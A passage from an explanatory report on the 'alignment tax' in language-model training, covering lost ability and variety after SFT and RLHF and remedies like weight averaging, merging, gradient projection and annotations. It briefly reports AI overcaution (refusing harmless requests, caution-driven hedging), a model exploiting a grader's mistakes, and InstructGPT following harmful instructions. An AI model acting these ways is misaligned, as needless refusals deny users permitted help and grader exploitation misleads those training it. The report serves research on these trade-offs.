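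Training had a clearer effect on how the judges applied the word "creative". When asked which text was more creative, the two base models chose a story over a copy with its words in random order 95% and 88% of the time. None of the trained models reliably did so, and Zephyr after SFT chose the scrambled copy 87% of the time. Every model passed the same test when asked which text was better instead. A developer who rewarded a model for stories that such a judge called "more creative" might therefore reward nonsense.

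The results are evidence against one way sharpening could reinforce itself, at least in these two model families. They don't refute typicality bias, which concerns the people and models that label training data, but they suggest it was not the main reason these models' stories became predictable, because most of the change came before DPO.

### Losses that neither mechanism explains

A loss that appears right after SFT, before preference training, cannot be caused by that model's preference training. This rules it out as the cause of InstructGPT's early losses on public tests and of most of the loss of variety that Karouzos and colleagues found in Olmo 3 Think. Typicality bias in comparisons and the KL-regularised objective can explain only later changes.

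Preference training can still affect a model indirectly if another model wrote its demonstrations, because SFT passes on any narrowness the teacher acquired from its own preference training. The student then learns that narrowness by copying the teacher, rather than by forgetting how to give varied answers or sharpening its own habits.

Too little data can also make a model's output less varied, even without preference training. Skobelev and colleagues trained thousands of small models on samples from an artificial language, using only next-token prediction. Some models' output was more repetitive than the language itself, especially when the models already favoured the language's most common continuations at the start of training.

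Not all studies find that SFT reduces variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which SFT preserved variety and DPO reduced it. Differences in the demonstrations may explain why the results vary, as Karouzos and colleagues suggest for two versions of Olmo 3.

Some models refuse or hedge because their training rewarded caution, and neither mechanism is needed to explain that. The mechanisms also don't explain why, in Bai and colleagues' experiments, RLHF weakened small models but improved large ones on many of the same tests. Larger models may have more capacity to learn new behaviour without disturbing the old, but Shenfeld, Chen and their colleagues tested forgetting only in language models with at most 8 billion parameters.

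## How far can the alignment tax be lowered?

Developers can recover much of the ability that a model loses in alignment training, and on some tests all of it. Most of their methods reduce forgetting by keeping the aligned model close to the original, while restoring variety in the model's outputs usually takes other methods. All of these methods have drawbacks, and some undo part of the alignment.

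### Training on the original text again

When RLHF lowered InstructGPT's scores on public tests, OpenAI kept training the model on samples of GPT-3's original text during RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues call the combined method PPO-ptx, after PPO, their reinforcement learning algorithm, and pretraining, another name for the training of a base model. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi}\!\left[r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma \, \mathbb{E}_{d}\big[\log \pi(d)\big].$$

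The first part is the usual RLHF objective, with the SFT model as the reference model. The second part is the average log-probability of a passage $d$ from GPT-3's training text, so raising it is ordinary next-token training. OpenAI set $\beta$ to 0.02 and $\gamma$ to 27.8, and used eight passages for every answer the model wrote during RLHF.

The table gives the largest model's losses compared with GPT-3, in points. A negative loss is a gain.

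| Test | Prompt | Loss after RLHF alone | Loss after RLHF with original text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | Plain | 20.6 | 4.5 |
| SQuADv2 | With worked examples | 17.8 | −0.2 |
| DROP | Plain | 14.5 | 12.3 |
| DROP | With worked examples | 7.5 | 1.9 |
| French to English | Plain | 14.8 | 4.6 |
| French to English | With worked examples | 13.4 | 3.2 |
| HellaSwag | Plain | 3.8 | −2.6 |
| HellaSwag | With worked examples | 3.2 | −2.9 |

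The original text removed more than two-thirds of the loss in every row except DROP with the plain prompt, where much of the loss probably comes from the style of the answers.

Contractors liked the two versions about equally, but the version with original text was less truthful with some prompts. When the prompt contained sample questions and answers, the share of true and informative answers on TruthfulQA fell from 75.2% to 68.9%, still far above GPT-3's 25.1%. When the prompt also included an instruction to reply "I have no comment" when uncertain, the share fell from 58.8% to 31.5%. These drops may be because web text repeats the misconceptions the test asks about. When the prompt contained only the instruction, the version with original text did better.

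Ouyang and colleagues tried a stronger KL penalty on their smallest model, using GPT-3 itself as the reference model. Even a penalty 100 times the usual strength did not restore the scores on SQuADv2 and DROP, and it sharply reduced the reward. The penalty compares the two models only on customers' prompts, so it gives little direct protection to abilities those prompts don't use.

The method requires extra computation and access to the original text. Developers who build on another company's open model often have no such access.

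### Averaging the weights

Lin and colleagues, who had traced how a small model's reading and translation scores fell as its reward rose, found a remedy that needs neither the original text nor more training. Model averaging combines each parameter's value before RLHF, $\theta_0$, with its value afterwards, $\theta_1$:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1.$$

If RLHF moves a parameter from 0.50 to 0.90, setting $\alpha$ to 0.5 gives 0.70. Suppose translation errors grow with the square of the parameter's distance from 0.50, and alignment errors with the square of its distance from 0.90. The halfway model then has only a quarter of the translation errors that RLHF caused, and keeps three-quarters of the alignment improvement. Real networks have billions of interacting parameters and less regular error curves, but averaging can work similarly if the first part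 of a change does little harm.

On OpenLLaMA-3B, averaging gave a better trade-off between reward and lost ability than nearly all the alternatives, which included stopping early, penalising changes to the parameters and strengthening the KL penalty. It also beat mixing in original training text on common-sense questions and translation, though not on reading comprehension. The mix contained up to four times as much original text as alignment data, but this was only about 0.13% of the original 1.2 trillion tokens, so some abilities may have been poorly represented.

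The effect of averaging depends on which layers are averaged. Lin and colleagues divided the model's 26 layers into three blocks and averaged one block at a time. Averaging the block nearest the input raised both the reward and the scores on other tasks. They argue that early layers handle basic features, such as the meanings of words, that every task needs. The models from before and after RLHF may have learned partly different features, and an averaged model can draw on both sets, which are less likely to fail together. Later layers are more specialised, so one task gains less from features learned for another. The supporting proof covers a much simpler, one-layer model.

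They therefore gave each of the three blocks its own ratio, kept the mean ratio fixed, and chose the combination that best reproduced high-scoring answers. Six or nine blocks gave slightly worse results than three, probably because the extra ratios overfitted to the reward. The table compares two finished assistants with their averaged versions. The first score column shows the share of comparisons each model won against GPT-4's answers, with GPT-4 as the judge.

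| Model | Win rate | Reading | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.1% | 37.5 | 66.3 | 36.6 |
| Zephyr-7B-β, averaged | 9.3% | 38.9 | 66.6 | 37.2 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3% | 41.2 | 66.3 | 38.1 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma, averaged | 11.5% | 42.5 | 66.4 | 38.7 |

The gains are small but consistent. Without scores for the same models before preference training, we can't tell how much of the original loss the averaging reversed.

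Lin and colleagues recommend $\alpha = 0.2$ and report no loss of reward at that setting. By their formula, this keeps only a fifth of the change that RLHF made to the weights. Either most of that change was unnecessary for the reward, or the recommended 0.2 is the weight on $\theta_0$ rather than on the RLHF model. Averaging also can't restore performance lost during SFT, because $\theta_0$ is the model after SFT.

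### Merging can restore calibration

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, merged finished assistants with their base models, a method that can also undo losses from SFT. They focused on calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives its answers a probability of 70%, about 70% of them are right.

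To measure calibration error, researchers group answers by confidence and average each group's gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight. A model that is 90% confident in every answer and right 40% of the time has an error of 0.5. Post-training produced errors of about this size in Google's Gemma 3 models. On GPQA, the models' average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90% without a matching rise in accuracy.

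The table shows how merging affected the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. ToxiGen tests for toxic language, and a higher score means safer behaviour.

| | Base model | Half base, half finished | 10% base, 90% finished | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro accuracy | 42.4% | 44.1% | 41.4% | 39.8% |
| MMLU-Pro calibration error | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
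| Instruction following (IFEval) | 19.4% | 47.5% | 76.2% | 77.1% |
| Hardest MATH problems | 16.3% | 43.0% | 55.1% | 55.8% |
| ToxiGen | 43.2 | 43.3 | 58.2 | 86.4 |

The half-and-half model scores higher than either original on this measure of knowledge, and it halves the calibration error. Hu and colleagues suggest this ratio as a simple default. However, the model loses 30 points on instruction following, 13 points on mathematics and nearly all the safety that post-training had added, as measured by ToxiGen. The merge with 90% of the finished model keeps most of the instruction following and mathematics, but it loses 28 points on ToxiGen and recovers only a fifth of the lost calibration.

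Hu and colleagues argue that a merged model is at least as safe as its base model, which anyone can already download. Their figures for Qwen2.5-7B don't quite support this. The base model scored 60.3 on ToxiGen, and all nine merged models scored between 57.8 and 59.3.

Merging helped larger models more. On MMLU-Pro, the best merges of the 12- and 27-billion-parameter models scored more than four points higher than the finished models, while small models gained little.

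### Changing the direction of each update

Averaging repairs the damage after training, while in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun and colleagues try to prevent it by altering each training update.

The gradient of a loss lists how quickly the loss rises as each parameter increases, and training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. For example, a model with two parameters might have a gradient of $g = (1, 0)$ for its loss on general tasks, so only the first parameter affects its general ability. The gradient of its safety loss is $s = (-2, 1)$. With a learning rate of 0.1, an ordinary update on the safety loss changes the parameters by $(0.2, -0.1)$. The safety loss falls by about 0.5, but the general loss rises by about 0.2.

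Gradient projection removes the part of $s$ that points along $g$:

$$\tilde{s} = s - \frac{\langle s, g \rangle}{\|g\|^2}\, g = (0, 1).$$

The update is now $(0, -0.1)$, which leaves the general loss unchanged to a first approximation. The safety loss falls by only 0.1, so the model needs more steps to become equally safe.

In a real model, Sun and colleagues compute gradients on several small data sets that cover abilities such as reasoning, coding and truthfulness. They remove the component of each safety update that lies along any of those gradients, and recompute the gradients at intervals because they change during training. The method works with both SFT and DPO and avoids large-scale training on old data, but updating the gradients takes extra computation.

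With projection, the average gain from SFT followed by DPO rose from 34.0% to 42.7% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 19.7% to 33.0% for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. These averages combine safety and general ability tests, so they show a better overall balance but don't measure how much general ability the method preserved.

Even in theory, the protection covers only abilities represented in the small data sets, and the calculation is accurate only for small steps, so errors can build up over thousands of updates. Sun and colleagues also say that interference between gradients is only one cause of the tax. For example, projection does not help when safety data teaches a model to refuse harmless requests.

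### Safety examples in the model's own words

If SFT does more damage when the demonstrations are unlike the model's own writing, having the model rewrite them in its own words should help. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (February 2026) tested this on s1.1-7B, a small reasoning model. The researchers had the model rephrase the reasoning and final answer of each safety example. They kept the original text when the new version ran past 5,000 tokens or commented on the instructions instead of carrying them out. Then they fine-tuned the model on the result.

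They used three collections of safety examples. DirectRefusal, which caused large losses in Huang and colleagues' experiments, repeats the same single sentence of reasoning in every example. STAR-1 and R1-ACT contain fuller reasoning. The reasoning score is the average over four tests of science, mathematics and general knowledge. The safety score is the average share of safe responses on three tests of harmful requests and jailbreaks.

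| Training data | Reasoning, original examples | Reasoning, rewritten examples | Safety, original examples | Safety, rewritten examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – | 38.3% | – |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Rewriting the examples recovered much of the lost reasoning performance on two of the three data sets, with little loss of safety. The main exception was the model trained on DirectRefusal, which responded safely to jailbreaks 91.2% of the time with rewritten examples, compared with 98.8% with the original examples. All three versions still reasoned worse than the original model, by between 9 and 16 points.

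The losses tracked how far training had shifted the model's outputs, which fits the research on forgetting. Rewriting DirectRefusal changes more than style, because it also replaces a single repeated sentence with varied text. R1-ACT already had reasoning written for each request, so its 21-point gain is better evidence that wording matters.

As few as ten examples were enough to make the model refuse effectively. The researchers suggest that safety training mostly activates knowledge the model already has. If so, much of the usual training may damage the model without making it much safer. But their safety tests only measure responses to harmful requests, so a model that also refused harmless ones could still score well.

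### Rewarding safe and useful reasoning

SAVeR², the work of a different team also led by a researcher named Sun, combines several of these ideas. Sun and colleagues first fine-tune a reasoning model on refusals that include reasoning, then use reinforcement learning on a mixture of safety and reasoning problems. For harmful requests, the safety reward has four parts:

- The reasoning assesses whether the request is safe.
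- Neither the reasoning nor the answer contains harmful material.
- The answer agrees with the safety assessment in the reasoning.
- The answer offers safe, constructive advice as well as a clear refusal.

They call these rewards verifiable, but a language model assigns them, using guidelines that another model writes for each request. The method scores programming and mathematical problems more reliably, by running code against tests or checking a number. Splitting the reward into four makes it harder for a model to earn a high total with one trick, though the model can still learn to exploit the grader's mistakes.

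SAVeR² also projects gradients, but only when safety and reasoning conflict. If the safety gradient in the two-parameter example were $(2, 1)$ instead, an ordinary update would lower the general loss by 0.2 and the safety loss by 0.5. The method in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* would still remove the first component, so the general loss would not improve and the safety loss would fall by only 0.1. SAVeR² would leave the update unchanged.

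If the safety and reasoning gradients conflicted often, projection would remove most of the safety update. To avoid this, Sun and colleagues choose the reasoning problems whose gradients conflict least with the safety gradient. This speeds up safety training but protects reasoning less, because it leaves out the problems on which safety training is most likely to hurt performance.

SAVeR² made models with up to 671 billion parameters safer without a loss of general reasoning, which is the broadest evidence for any of these remedies. However, the procedure is complicated. It needs a strong model to write the first examples, several sampled answers to each candidate problem, and a grader to score those answers. It also selects problems of moderate difficulty for each model, because a model learns little from problems it already solves nearly every time.

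### Restoring variety

One of the easiest ways to get more varied answers is to change only the prompt. Instead of asking for one joke, a user asks for five with a probability for each, and a program picks one at random according to those probabilities. Zhang, Yu and colleagues, who measured typicality bias, call this verbalized sampling. It helps because the most typical reply to a request for a joke is one familiar joke, while a typical reply to a request for several contains different ones. The method also uses models' ability to state how often different answers should occur, an ability that can survive alignment training.

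Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, tested a related prompt that asks for several different answers at once but not for their probabilities. They had Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters write stories, and measured how much the stories varied in features such as genre, location and the main character's name. Asking for several stories at once increased variety, but not to the base models' level. Variety rose with model size among the base models but generally fell with size among the assistants.

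Springer and colleagues propose a deeper change, which separates what an answer is about from how the model writes it. Let $z$ be a short annotation that lists an answer's topic and other features. The demonstrations then combine two distributions:

$$q(y \mid x) = \sum_z R_{\text{demo}}(z \mid x)\; Q_{\text{demo}}(y \mid x, z).$$

Ordinary SFT copies both the way the demonstrations are written and their mix of subjects. Suppose a base model would set 40% of its stories at home, 30% at sea and 30% in a war, but 90% of the demonstrations take place at home. SFT teaches the model to write better stories and also to set 90% of them at home. The new method tries to learn $Q_{\text{demo}}$, the way of writing, while keeping the base model's mix of subjects.

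To do this, the developers put annotations in front of the documents used to train the base model, so that it learns to write an annotation and then a matching text. During SFT, each demonstration also has an annotation, but the annotation's tokens don't count towards the loss. The finished model writes an annotation and then an answer that fits it. Its annotations are roughly as varied as the base model's.

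For a model with 2.5 billion parameters, this method closed about 85% of the gap in story variety between the base model and the assistant, and it balanced variety and quality better than standard SFT. The gap may not close completely because training the model's answers still changes parameters that it uses to write annotations. Like training on documents about well-behaved AI, the method has to start before post-training, so it can't repair an existing assistant without further training on annotated text.

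Fine-tuning on varied human answers can repair a loss of variety. Skobelev and colleagues used it to move small models towards the human level of variety. Springer and colleagues, by contrast, found that more SFT examples made stories less varied. The two results are compatible because SFT moves a model towards the level of variety in its demonstrations, whether high or low.

This remedy needs many answers from the population that the model should match. Even then, a model can match the variety of people's answers without matching how often they give each one. If people choose A, B and C 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, a model that chooses them 20%, 30% and 50% of the time is just as varied. The remedy also has a different aim from preference training. Matching people's frequencies is useful for simulating a survey, but not for an assistant that should avoid common misconceptions.

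### What the remedies cannot remove

Nearly all these methods preserve something from before alignment training, such as the model's original training text, its parameters or its choice of subjects. Most therefore require access to the model's parameters, and some to its original training data. A customer who can only send prompts to a commercial assistant can ask for several answers at once, but can't merge the assistant with its base model.

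The evidence also comes mostly from small open models. The tests of weight averaging, gradient projection and rewritten safety examples used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and Skobelev and colleagues' models had about 2 to 4 billion. Hu and colleagues tested models with up to 27 billion. Only SAVeR² and OpenAI's mix of original text have results from models with more than 100 billion parameters, and the OpenAI results are from 2022. A method that protects a 7-billion-parameter model might fail or be unnecessary in a much larger one.

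Even if the model regained all its lost scores, alignment would still require labour and computing power. OpenAI needed people to write demonstrations and rank answers, and to save money it paid only one contractor to judge most comparisons. The training took little computation compared with training GPT-3. Later methods replace some of the human work with language models, which adds computation and makes the result depend on those models' judgement.

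Refusals add to the alignment tax in a different way. Better training can reduce needless refusals, but a model that rightly declines to help with an attack is less useful to the attacker, and the only way to remove that loss is to let the model help. InstructGPT's tax was low partly because it seldom refused. During training, OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness to the user first, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the models usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm. When told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than GPT-3.
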